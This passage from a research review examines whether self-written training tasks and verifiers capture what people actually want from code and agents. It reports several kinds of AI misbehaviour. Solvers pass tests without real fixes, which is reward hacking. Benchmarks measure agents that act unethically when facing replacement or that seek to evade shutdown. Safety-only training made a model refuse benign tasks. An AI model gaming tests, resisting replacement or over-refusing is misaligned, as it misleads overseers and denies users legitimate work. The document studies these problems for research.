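After two rounds, the solver reached 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Its score on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests command-line work and was not used in training, rose from 11.0% to 17.2%. Ordinary self-play with the same teacher, but without the new rules for choosing tasks and rewarding the injector, reached 29.9% and 14.7% respectively.

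Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that was slightly weaker than the solver overall. The solver still improved, so it was not just copying a better model. On the 688 problems that all the models completed, the trained solver fixed 208, compared with 195 before training and 192 for the teacher. Its fixes included 25 problems that neither the untrained solver nor the teacher had fixed. More tasks did not always help. With 1,000 source problems instead of 101, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, but the score on TerminalBench fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

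A frozen teacher gives the proposer a fixed reference while the solver changes. If the teacher repeatedly fixes a bug, the bug is probably fixable, and its tests probably do not fail at random. But the same tests check both the teacher's repairs and the solver's, so the teacher's repairs cannot reveal what those tests leave out. Liang and colleagues warn that passing tests does not guarantee a correct or secure repair, and they want people to review repairs before anyone uses them.

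### Repairing tasks before training

Supporters of automatic checks also think that most bad tasks can be found and fixed. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 artificial websites, including shops, banks and clinics. A language model generated the sites and 6,842 tasks to carry out on them. For each task, it also wrote a completion condition that a program could check against the site's records.

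The sites looked plausible, but only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that a search could find a sequence of actions that met the completion condition. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another, the "add to cart" button put nothing in the cart, and no button on the site could record an order as placed. An agent would have failed this task whatever it did, and the failure would still have counted against it in training.

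Zhang and colleagues combined fixed rules, which find faults such as dead links and malformed data, with four inspectors based on GPT-4. The system then repaired the faults in order of importance. Within three rounds, the share of feasible tasks rose to 90.7%, and the finished method reached 94.8%. Fixed rules alone reached 53.2%, so most of the improvement depended on a language model's judgment. The search for feasible tasks had also guided the repairs, which could have inflated the result. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a second search program, which gave 92.9%, and replayed 240 tasks themselves, which gave 91.7%.

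Repair also improved training. A very small agent, with under 10 million parameters, practised on either the raw or the repaired sites and then took three existing benchmarks:

| Training | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finished tasks | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for partial progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

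Feasibility is a form of validity and does not guarantee faithfulness. If the condition for the mouse task had required only that an order exist, an agent that bought a $200 keyboard would have met it, and the task would have counted as feasible.

Zhang and colleagues also put single faults back into repaired sites to see which did the most damage. Wrong or implausible content was the most common fault in the raw sites but often did little harm, whereas missing buttons and impossible conditions did a lot. They conclude that checking should focus on faults that block tasks or corrupt the reward, which makes sense for efficient training. But they measured harm by how often the agent later succeeded on other artificial sites, where success again meant meeting model-written conditions. An agent could score well on this measure even if those conditions specified the wrong things.

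Noronha and colleagues try to avoid impossible tasks by working out the answer before writing the request. Their system first drafts a blueprint containing a solution, the data the solution needs and the marking criteria. It then builds a database and runs the solution on it to compute the right answer. The request and the database must together contain enough information to meet the criteria, a rule they call the answerability invariant.

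In Noronha and colleagues' main example, an invented purchasing manager asks whether his metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The right answer is no, because only 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time and company policy requires 90%. The system planted 12 further deliveries under an old name for the same category of goods, and an agent that counts them breaks one of the marking criteria. A real manager might want those deliveries counted. A validation step looks for other equally defensible answers, but it did not remove the criterion. The task is answerable, though its specification may be too strong. Noronha and colleagues evaluated the difficulty and quality of such tasks, but did not test whether training on them improves a model.

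### What a sound verifier guarantees

Wilf and colleagues define soundness with two sets. For a given problem, let Y be the set of acceptable programs and Z the set that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if

Z ⊆ Y

which means that every program it accepts is acceptable. They use a small example to show that tests are unsound. Suppose the problem is to recognise prime numbers and the only test asks about 3. A program that answers "yes" for 3 and "no" for every other number passes the test, but it is plainly wrong. Verus, by contrast, is sound with respect to the specification.

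This comparison uses "acceptable" in two senses. In the prime-number example, a program is acceptable if it does what the person who set the problem wanted, whereas for Verus it is acceptable if it satisfies the formal specification. The lone test is also sound by the second standard, because every program that passes it satisfies the specification "answer yes for 3".

A third set makes the gap clear. Let W be the programs that people would want. Training should reward only wanted programs, so it needs Z ⊆ W. That follows from two conditions:

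Z ⊆ Y (the verifier is sound)

Y ⊆ W (the specification is not too weak)

Verus secures the first condition but cannot secure the second, because nothing it checks refers to W. The comparison with AlphaZero hides this problem because Y and W are the same in chess, where the rules define winning and the program has no other purpose. They differ for the lender's customer records, since a proof that there is one row per address does not cover speed or the audit trail.

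A specification can also be faithful but not worth satisfying. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) model mathematical theorems as a network with links between those of similar meaning. They show that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and new conjectures come from a suitable random walk along the links. But they note that in practice, models that write conjectures tend to produce artificially complex theorems of no fundamental importance. Because a proof checker doesn't filter out these theorems, Chen and Li propose a separate measure of diversity to steer the conjecture-writing model away from them.

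Wei and colleagues, who built one of the most successful systems, describe a similar danger in their own method. A proposer trained to reach a particular solve rate could set only long multiplications and add digits as the solver improves. Every answer would be checkable, but the solver would learn little besides multiplication. In addition to automatic checks, they recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real work and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

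### Human-made benchmarks as evidence

The best reply to this objection is that practice on self-written specifications helps models solve SWE-bench problems. Those problems come from people who wanted something fixed or added, and their tests come from the developers who did it. If self-written specifications had little to do with what people want, practice on them should not help with such problems. The improvement is good evidence that the tasks were faithful enough, on the whole, to teach useful skills. But a benchmark gives one score for a whole curriculum, and that score could rise even if many of the individual specifications were wrong.

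In SWE-bench Pro, 30% of the tasks are broken. This supports the complaint about human-written tasks, but it also makes the main benchmark for judging self-written ones less reliable, and OpenAI no longer recommends using it. Broken tasks affect scores both before and after training, so they probably do not account for the whole gain. But some have tests that check too little, and a model that has practised passing tests might gain points on those with incomplete repairs.

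Even a flawless set of tests of this kind would mostly measure whether the code works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness. This was needed because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

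Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other code, and some passed the tests for the reported problem without solving it. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

METR did not study self-play, so these results cannot show that self-written tasks make code harder to maintain. But they do limit what a benchmark gain can prove. The model's code could have become easier or harder to maintain as its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 10.4 points, and the tests would have given the same score either way.

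## The view that intent is lost before any check

In METR's study, maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, often for reasons no test covered. People who think intent is lost before any check would consider this typical. They argue that the decisive loss happens while someone writes the specification, and that a stricter check can't make up for it.

### What practitioners report

Much of the evidence comes from NaPiRE, short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering", a series of international surveys of people who build software. For the 2014/15 round, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, analysed complete answers from 228 organisations in ten countries, with one respondent for each company or business unit. Respondents saw a list of 21 problems that earlier studies had reported, and picked the five that were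 most critical in their own work. These were the most common choices:

| Problem | Respondents who picked it | Of those, share who said it had caused a project to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 48% | 39% |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 41% | 48% |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 33% | 51% |
| Underspecified requirements, too abstract to settle what to build | 33% | 37% |
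| Not enough time | 32% | 33% |

Incomplete or hidden requirements ranked among the top three problems in every group when the researchers divided the companies by size and working method. In small companies with agile teams, which work in short steps and show the customer each new version, 18 of 30 respondents picked this problem, so frequent contact with a customer doesn't seem to remove it.

Some respondents described how a requirement becomes hidden. *Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2017) quotes one who blamed "Hidden requirements that are obvious to the customer", which would also describe the lender's audit trail. Another article titled *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández and Wagner, 2016) reports on the survey's first round. It quotes a respondent whose team discovered the hidden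 requirements only after the software had failed its acceptance test, the customer's trial before taking delivery. The team then had to deal with them as an emergency.

The figures for unclear non-functional requirements are less consistent. Among the 92 agile organisations that Wagner and colleagues examined, the median answer was 4 on a scale where 5 means full agreement that the problem occurs, the same as for incomplete requirements. Among the 58 German companies in the first round, the median was a neutral 3, compared with 4 for incomplete requirements. In the full sample of 228, the problem did not reach the top ten, so at most 18% of respondents picked it. This may be partly because a quality nobody mentioned counts as a hidden requirement rather than an unclear one. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo, Scott and colleagues, 2019) found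 that in the 2018 round, between 23% and 31% of 398 respondents considered maintainability, reliability, usability or performance important but did not document it.

All these numbers reflect respondents' opinions. The 48% is a share of respondents, not of projects or requirements. The organisers invited the participants and cannot tell how well the group represents the industry. Hindsight may also distort the answers, since a developer who delivered the wrong thing has a reason to blame the customer's request.

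Older, better-known figures are even less reliable. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (Burkin, 2023) reviews the 1994 CHAOS report, in which 365 IT executives named incomplete requirements and a lack of user involvement as the leading causes of cancelled projects. Later researchers found that the report's cost overruns were far higher than those in other studies of the time, and that its selection of respondents had probably favoured troubled projects. Burkin also reports mixed evidence on the common claim that a requirements error can cost 100 times more to fix after delivery. A study of 171 projects found that, in most cases, later fixes did not take significantly longer. Omissions in specifications may therefore be common but not always the most expensive kind of mistake.

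### Missing requirements at Ericsson

Problem reports filed during a company's ordinary work do not depend on memory as survey answers do. Frattini (2024), in *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality*, studied such reports at Ericsson, the telecommunications company, where experts record the stage of development at which each problem began. He took the 100 reports from January 2021 to September 2023 that the experts had traced to requirements work and extracted 101 statements about what had gone wrong. He and a senior engineer reviewed the doubtful statements and discarded 21 that turned out to have other causes.

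Of the remaining 80 statements, 53 attributed the problem to a missing requirement, 11 to an inconsistency and only 8 to an ambiguity. Most of the missing requirements led to code that behaved wrongly, and others led to features not being built. Frattini notes that earlier studies also found that ambiguity matters less in practice than researchers often assume.

Frattini also interviewed eight engineers who turn requirements into designs, and asked them about eleven kinds of fault, including incompleteness and ambiguity. The fault they described most often was a requirement that prescribes a solution instead of explaining the problem. They also mentioned requirements that were too long, too dense or combined several demands in one. Missing requirements, which dominated the reports, were not among the four faults that came up repeatedly in the statements he analysed. This may be because readers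 notice a badly written requirement more easily than a missing one. The comparison is rough because he left out 44 of the 84 interview statements as too vague.

A log of this kind contains only the problems that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to measure how much intent is lost. If the lender's new program wrote no audit trail, nobody would report the problem until an auditor or a lawyer asked for the trail. Frattini also took his reports from one company and selected those that had begun with the requirements, so his count can't be used to compare mistakes in specifications with mistakes in code.

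The line between "missing" and "ambiguous" is not sharp either. The request to remove duplicate records is ambiguous about which record to keep, but it could equally be described as missing a requirement to keep the newest. Ambiguities may also be rare in the log because engineers settle many by asking a colleague before they write code. A model that picks one reading without asking could turn more of them into faults, so the ratio of 53 to 8 might not hold for specifications that models write or read.

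### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A second argument comes from economics and law and does not depend on surveys. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions, with a contract. A complete contract would state what a hired person receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

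Many of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to rewards. Writers can't think of every circumstance, so they leave out the audit trail. Thinking and drafting take effort, so a writer may stop at a test with five rows when a million would reveal that the program is slow. Some things that matter are also hard to measure, such as whether another programmer will find the code easy to change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They add that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more.

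Contract economics also gives a reason to doubt that stricter checks are always better. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can then work better than pay based on a precise measure. Similarly, a stronger reward for correct output could draw a solver's effort away from readable code, even if every score were accurate.

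Contracts between people usually work even when they are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her way, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose future work, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. Law and custom supply what lawyers call implied terms. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes has no such terms, so it knocks the vase over.

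Unlike this robot, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about vases and audit trails, so it can recognize an implied term. But it gets no reward for respecting the term, because the five-row test gives a program the same score with or without an audit log.

### When optimising a partial reward does harm

A reward can leave things out and still be useful, as self-play's gains on software benchmarks suggest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward does harm instead. They make these assumptions:

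- A person values L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible, and C also rises with each attribute. Once the limit is reached, getting more of one attribute therefore means giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- A machine pursues a proxy, an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy rises with each of those J.
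- The machine keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. They prove this with an exchange argument. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its lowest level. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy's value, so the machine could not have settled.

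For example, suppose a solver can divide nine units of effort among three qualities of the customer-records program: correct rows, speed and the audit trail. The manager's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a quality is worth less to her than the one before. The proxy is the same sum taken over only the qualities it names.

| Qualities in the proxy | Effort on rows, speed and trail | Manager's utility |
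|---|---|---|
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| Rows and speed | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 |
| Rows only | 9, 0, 0 | 3 |

If the solver had started from equal shares, a proxy that counts only correct rows would have lowered the manager's utility from 5.20 to 3. Utility could not have fallen further because no quality can drop below zero.

The second theorem gives the condition under which utility can become arbitrarily low. For every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, the machine will drive utility down to any chosen level u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof goes as follows:

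1. Choose any level u, however low, and take all possible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. Call that state s*.
2. Starting from s*, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s*.
3. No state in the set has a higher proxy value than s*, so the new state must be outside the set and have utility below u.
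4. A machine that brings the proxy ever closer to its maximum will eventually pass the value at s* and stay above it. From then on, utility stays below u.

If no possible state has utility of at least u, there is nothing to prove. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set of possible states with utility of at least u is not compact for some u, they can construct a proxy that a machine could push towards its maximum while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

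The customer-records example can show this larger loss if we let speed and the audit trail fall below zero. The solver might, for instance, remove working logging, which frees effort for the rows but leaves damage for somebody to repair. Each unit below zero lowers the manager's utility by one unit, and the proxy still includes only correct rows.

| Lowest level of speed and trail | Effort on rows | Proxy | Manager's utility |
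|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| −8 | 25 | 5 | 5 − 16 = −11 |
| −20 | 49 | 7 | 7 − 40 = −33 |

The proxy keeps improving while the manager becomes worse off, and the loss has no limit if the two omitted qualities can keep falling.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, total utility first rises and then falls. An early improvement is therefore poor evidence that further optimisation will help.

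Real training differs from these assumptions in ways that could make the loss much smaller. It stops long before the reward reaches its maximum. Good qualities also do not always compete. For example, an index makes the customer program faster without making its output less correct. The theorem also concerns a single fixed proxy, whereas a self-generated curriculum contains thousands of tasks. If one test does not measure speed but another sets a time limit, the solver still gets some reward for speed.

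A quality that nearly every task leaves out would be the closest thing to an omitted attribute in such a curriculum. Such an omission is more likely when one model writes all the tasks from one prompt than when many people with different concerns write them, because the model's omissions may follow a pattern. But the theorem cannot show that they do, or how large the resulting loss would be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some further assumptions, a person can avoid the decline by revising the proxy often enough.

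### Projects without a customer

The surveys, Ericsson's reports and the theory of contracts all involve one party who wants something and another who tries to provide it. A self-play loop may have neither a customer nor a developer, which makes the analogy weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

Human developers repair many specifications as they work. The engineers at Ericsson told Frattini that an unclear requirement did less harm when the person using it had helped write it, and that experience and extra conversations also helped. Missing requirements still made up about two-thirds of the statements from the problem reports. If people who know the product and can ask questions miss omissions, a solver with no one to ask is even less likely to catch them.

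A human project also ends with a delivery, which can reveal hidden requirements, as it did for the respondent whose team failed an acceptance test. In *Absolute Zero* or *R-Zero*, no customer receives the solver's work, so no complaint can reveal what a task left out. DeepSeek's newer pipeline is a partial exception because staff and outside partners send back complaints from real work.

But some causes of poor requirements in human projects may not affect models much. Respondents from the 228 organisations that Méndez Fernández and colleagues surveyed often blamed a lack of time or inexperienced staff, and some blamed language barriers. A proposer can work in many languages, draft a specification in seconds and check it against a long list of common omissions. It can do less about another cause in the survey, customers who don't know what they want.

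A more basic objection is that self-written tasks are only exercises, like a pianist's scales. If no one wants the program that a task describes, the task can't have left out a customer's requirement. The 48% from NaPiRE could not then be used to estimate how many self-written tasks are faulty.

This objection is right about some tasks. The output-prediction tasks in *Absolute Zero*, for example, practise one skill and are not presented as requests. The objection is also right that a single exercise need not cover every skill. A drill on correct output can leave out speed, provided that the model practises that skill elsewhere or already has it.

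But the objection is weaker when a task resembles something a user might ask for. Suppose a task says "remove duplicate customer records" and its test rewards a program that keeps the oldest. The solver may learn to treat such requests that way. Nobody wanted the practice program, but a sales manager who later makes the same request will want hers to work. Exercises are useful only because their lessons carry over to real work, and bad lessons may carry over too.

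Given this objection, each task still needs to be faithful to future users, but so does the curriculum as a whole.

### Specification as the scarce part of software work

When writing code was slow, a vague specification often went to a programmer who would notice the gaps. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that models have changed this by making code quick to write. Their paradox is that the better AI becomes at producing software, the more the result depends on good specifications written by people.

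They build on the software engineer Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental complexity, which comes from programming tools and methods, and essential complexity, which belongs to the problem itself, such as the laws and customs that govern a lender's records. They say AI reduces accidental complexity, but somebody still has to understand the problem. An experienced developer might question a contradictory requirement, whereas a model may produce plausible code that follows it. If the model also writes the tests and documentation from the same text, one misreading can spread to all three.

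Sirqueira and Faciroli call one of the resulting dangers "specification overfitting", in which a program fits the written specification closely but fails in situations the specification omits. An example would be a program that passes the five-row test but takes 14 hours on the real customer table. They also describe "specification debt", a build-up of incomplete or inconsistent specifications whose faults reappear each time a model generates a new version of the software.

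The article is mainly an argument, and its evidence is indirect. In one experiment it cites, models judged whether texts complied with regulations. GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it saw a whole paragraph instead of a single sentence, and two other models improved by similar amounts. Sirqueira and Faciroli take this as support for careful specification. The experiment shows only that missing context lowers a model's accuracy, not that a person has to supply the context, because the missing information was in the surrounding text, where a model could have looked for it.

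Their claim that models cannot infer what an organisation implicitly wants also needs more support, because they report no experiment testing it. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) surveys research in which AI already does part of this work. Systems have found ambiguities in feature requests and financial specifications, detected changes to requirements in laws, and checked whether data-processing agreements were complete. But completeness is easiest to check when a document's required contents are already written down, and nobody had recorded that the sales manager relied on her old database.

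## The view that models can supply the missing intent

Language models are trained on text that includes statutes, coding standards, bug reports and complaints, in which people often write down what somebody else left out. People who think models can supply the missing intent argue that this training teaches a model most of the unstated requirements that a human colleague would understand. A model writing a task for a lender could then add a check for the audit trail that the sales manager never mentioned. Even without that check, a solver built from the same model might create the audit trail by default.

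This argument combines the claims that the model has learned the intent, that it writes the intent into its tasks, and that training preserves whatever the tasks leave out. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all three. But a model could have learned about audit trails, leave them out of every test it writes, and then stop logging as a result of training.

### What a model knows without being told

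Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't state. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), stated ten of them in each prompt, and checked the output against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A requirement for an audit trail is also conditional, since only some companies need one.

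The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old, and current ones would probably do better. But the list of requirements may also have made them look better than they were. GPT-4o extracted some requirements from existing prompts and proposed the rest, and people then chose the important ones. The list therefore left out any requirement that was neither in those prompts nor proposed by GPT-4o.

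A model that ignores an unstated wish may still have recognised it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six small open models messages in which a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages end with the same words, and only an earlier sentence shows which the person wants. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this from the model's internal activity just before it replies. The probe was right every time, even for phrasings it had not seen, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. When the person only implied the wish, for example by calling the object a birthday present, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time.

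Three of the six models nevertheless often offered feedback to people who wanted recognition. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, respected the wish in 65% of its replies. The share rose to 98% when Kwon shifted the model's internal activity along a direction closely related to the one the probe used. The distinction was also present in two models that had not yet received instruction training, which supports the idea that models learn about intent from ordinary text. But a choice between praise and criticism is much simpler than a legal duty, so the experiment doesn't show how much else models know.

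*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 larger models as agents on 205 simulated tasks based on phone actions. A user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, expecting it to spare active projects and files that have no backup. The agent can discover such constraints by exploring the simulated environment. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Agents probably do better in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. They also required at least one leading model to pass each task, so models of the time could meet the hidden requirements but didn't do so reliably.

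### From knowing to writing

A proposer has to think of a requirement in advance and put it into a specification, which takes more than recognising the requirement when it matters. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) tried this at eSentire, a cybersecurity company, in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*. They used transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, in which staff described their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first extracted the requirements that staff had stated. It then used the transcripts and a list of the company's software tools to infer latent requirements, meaning useful software that nobody had asked for.

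One interview, for example, covered how team leads assess their analysts. Listening to call recordings took two hours per analyst each month, so the model suggested software to transcribe and screen the calls.

Two of the company's experts, neither an author, rated all 104 suggestions. On average, they thought 75% would save a moderate or large amount of time. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One expert expected 57% of the suggestions to save a large amount of time, and the other expected 27% to. Both found many of the ideas new, but they complained of missing technical detail in about half of their comments. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the suggestions as starting points for further discussion with staff.

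The experiment shows that a model can propose things people hadn't thought to request. It doesn't show how many unstated requirements the model missed, because nobody had a complete list. The rating scale also favours requirements that save time, so an audit trail would have scored badly however necessary it was. Sivakumar and colleagues say that a better definition of latent requirements should also consider laws and ethics. Another limitation is that people conducted the interviews. When models do the interviewing, they almost never bring out preferences about visual style, according to *ReqElicitGym* (2026).

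Rubrics allow a more direct comparison between what models write and what people write. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which they knew which answer people preferred. A judging model had to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by human experts who had seen only the instruction. These are some of the results:

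| Judging model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The judges could apply most of the human criteria when given them, so they must have understood them well enough, but they failed to propose many of them on their own. Five methods of writing rubrics with a model recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. The best method started from general criteria that people had chosen. Writing more rubrics for the same instruction hardly helped.

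One instruction was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%, and a solver trained on that rubric would learn to guess missing details instead of asking for them.

These pairs overstate the problem for ordinary tasks because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose difficult ones, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap was largest for safety, where judges were right in 25% to 39% of cases with their own rubrics and in about 90% or more with human rubrics. A model can also think of a requirement but formalize it incorrectly, as in the GPT-4 specification that an empty list satisfied.

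### Learning from a document of principles

People can make the writing easier by stating general principles and leaving the model to work out what they require in particular cases. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, gave a model a document of this kind, known as a model spec, and had it train itself to follow it. They adapted the document from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It has chapters on being safe, ethical and helpful, with eight principles in all. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, then played every role:

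1. It wrote short scenarios from a list of 12 domains, such as medicine, and three sources of danger: a malicious user, misleading outside material, and the model's own misaligned goals. It kept 935 scenarios.
2. It turned each scenario into pairs of nearly identical tasks, with a rubric for each task. The two tasks differed in one fact that changed the right response.
3. It checked that its sample good answers passed the rubrics and its sample bad answers failed, and that nothing contradicted the document. It also attempted the tasks and rejected pairs that were too easy. When a pair failed a check, the model revised it.
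4. It trained on the 14,274 tasks that survived, again acting as judge.

In one pair, a project leader approves an analysis that uses old ecological data. In the first version, she lets the assistant keep the data for later questions, and in the second, she approves only a single analysis. The assistant should therefore keep the data in the first version and discard it in the second. The rubric for the first version penalises needless caution, so an assistant loses marks if it discards the data despite having permission to keep it.

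Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues tried two ways of training. For imitation, the model wrote 16 answers to each task with the document in view, and then learned to produce the best of them without seeing the document. For reinforcement learning, the reward was

R = (share of rubric criteria met) × (share of relevant document sections respected)

An answer that meets four of six criteria and respects six of eight relevant sections earns 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5. The training tasks were written dilemmas with one answer each, but the first two benchmarks in this table put the model in the position of an agent that acts over many steps:

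| Benchmark score | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful requests carried out (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, benign tasks completed (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment, unethical acts by an e-mail agent facing replacement (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval, pursuit of goals such as evading shutdown (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |

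This is the best evidence for the view that models can supply missing intent, because the training carried over to situations the tasks did not contain. But the elaborate tasks account for only part of the gain. In a simpler method, the model wrote plain prompts, answered them with the document in view and learned to imitate those answers. This cut the Agentic Misalignment score to 11.6 but also lowered the benign AgentHarm score to 71.8.

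People supplied the principles, the domains and the sources of danger. The model worked out what the principles meant in thousands of cases, which is useful but different from noticing that a principle is missing. The judge's instructions for the check in step 3 include the line "Silence is NOT a contradiction", so a rubric can pass even if it omits something the document requires. The second factor in the reward partly makes up for this by comparing answers with every relevant section of the document. Neither factor can detect something that the document itself leaves out.

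### What training keeps

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues also changed the document that the model saw while generating its training answers:

| Document | Result |
|---|---|
| Values-based: principles with explanations, including helpfulness | Large drop in misalignment, with the benign score unchanged |
| Rules-based: detailed sub-rules in place of the explanations | Roughly the same |
| Titles only: the principles without any explanation | Smaller drop in misalignment |
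| Safety-only: no chapter on helpfulness | Largest drop in misalignment, but the benign AgentHarm score fell from 76.6 to 66.8 |
| Helpful-only: nothing but the chapter on helpfulness | Little effect on harmful requests or power-seeking, and the weakest result on Agentic Misalignment |

The safety-only result is evidence against the claim that training preserves what a specification leaves out. The model was already helpful and could complete the benign tasks before this training. Training it on a specification that no longer mentioned helpfulness lowered its usefulness score by nearly ten points. The margin of error is roughly five points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

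Helpfulness may be unusually easy to lose in this way, because refusing a request is a simple way to be safe. Training with the full document mostly preserved other abilities that the document doesn't cover. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 85.2% to 82.0% with imitation and to 84.2% with reinforcement learning. This difference between helpfulness and other abilities fits the earlier argument from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that an omitted quality suffers most when it competes with a rewarded one. The experiment involved only one round of training, so it didn't test whether the gains or the preserved abilities would last through several.

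Updates to commercial models provide similar but less direct evidence. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Many things may have changed between versions, so self-written tasks may not be the cause. But a behavior seems less likely to survive an update when the prompt doesn't specify it.

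### Alignment as generalisation

*SIGMA* trained a model on some requirements and found that it did better on others. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a mathematical framework for this, called Aligned-PAC learning. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard theory of when a model that does well on sampled examples will also do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC learning covers when a model that does well on sampled requirements will also do well on new ones.

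Each requirement has a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, with three parts:

- a loss function ℓ, which scores how badly a model h does on an example x
- a distribution D, from which the examples come
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable

The proxies themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a model with the lowest chance of failing a proxy drawn from T:

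risk(h) = Pr [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ], for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

For the customer-records program, one proxy could measure how often the program keeps an outdated record, with a limit of 1%. Another could measure how often it takes more than a minute on a million rows, with a limit of 5%. The program either passes or fails each proxy, so keeping perfect records can't compensate for being slow.

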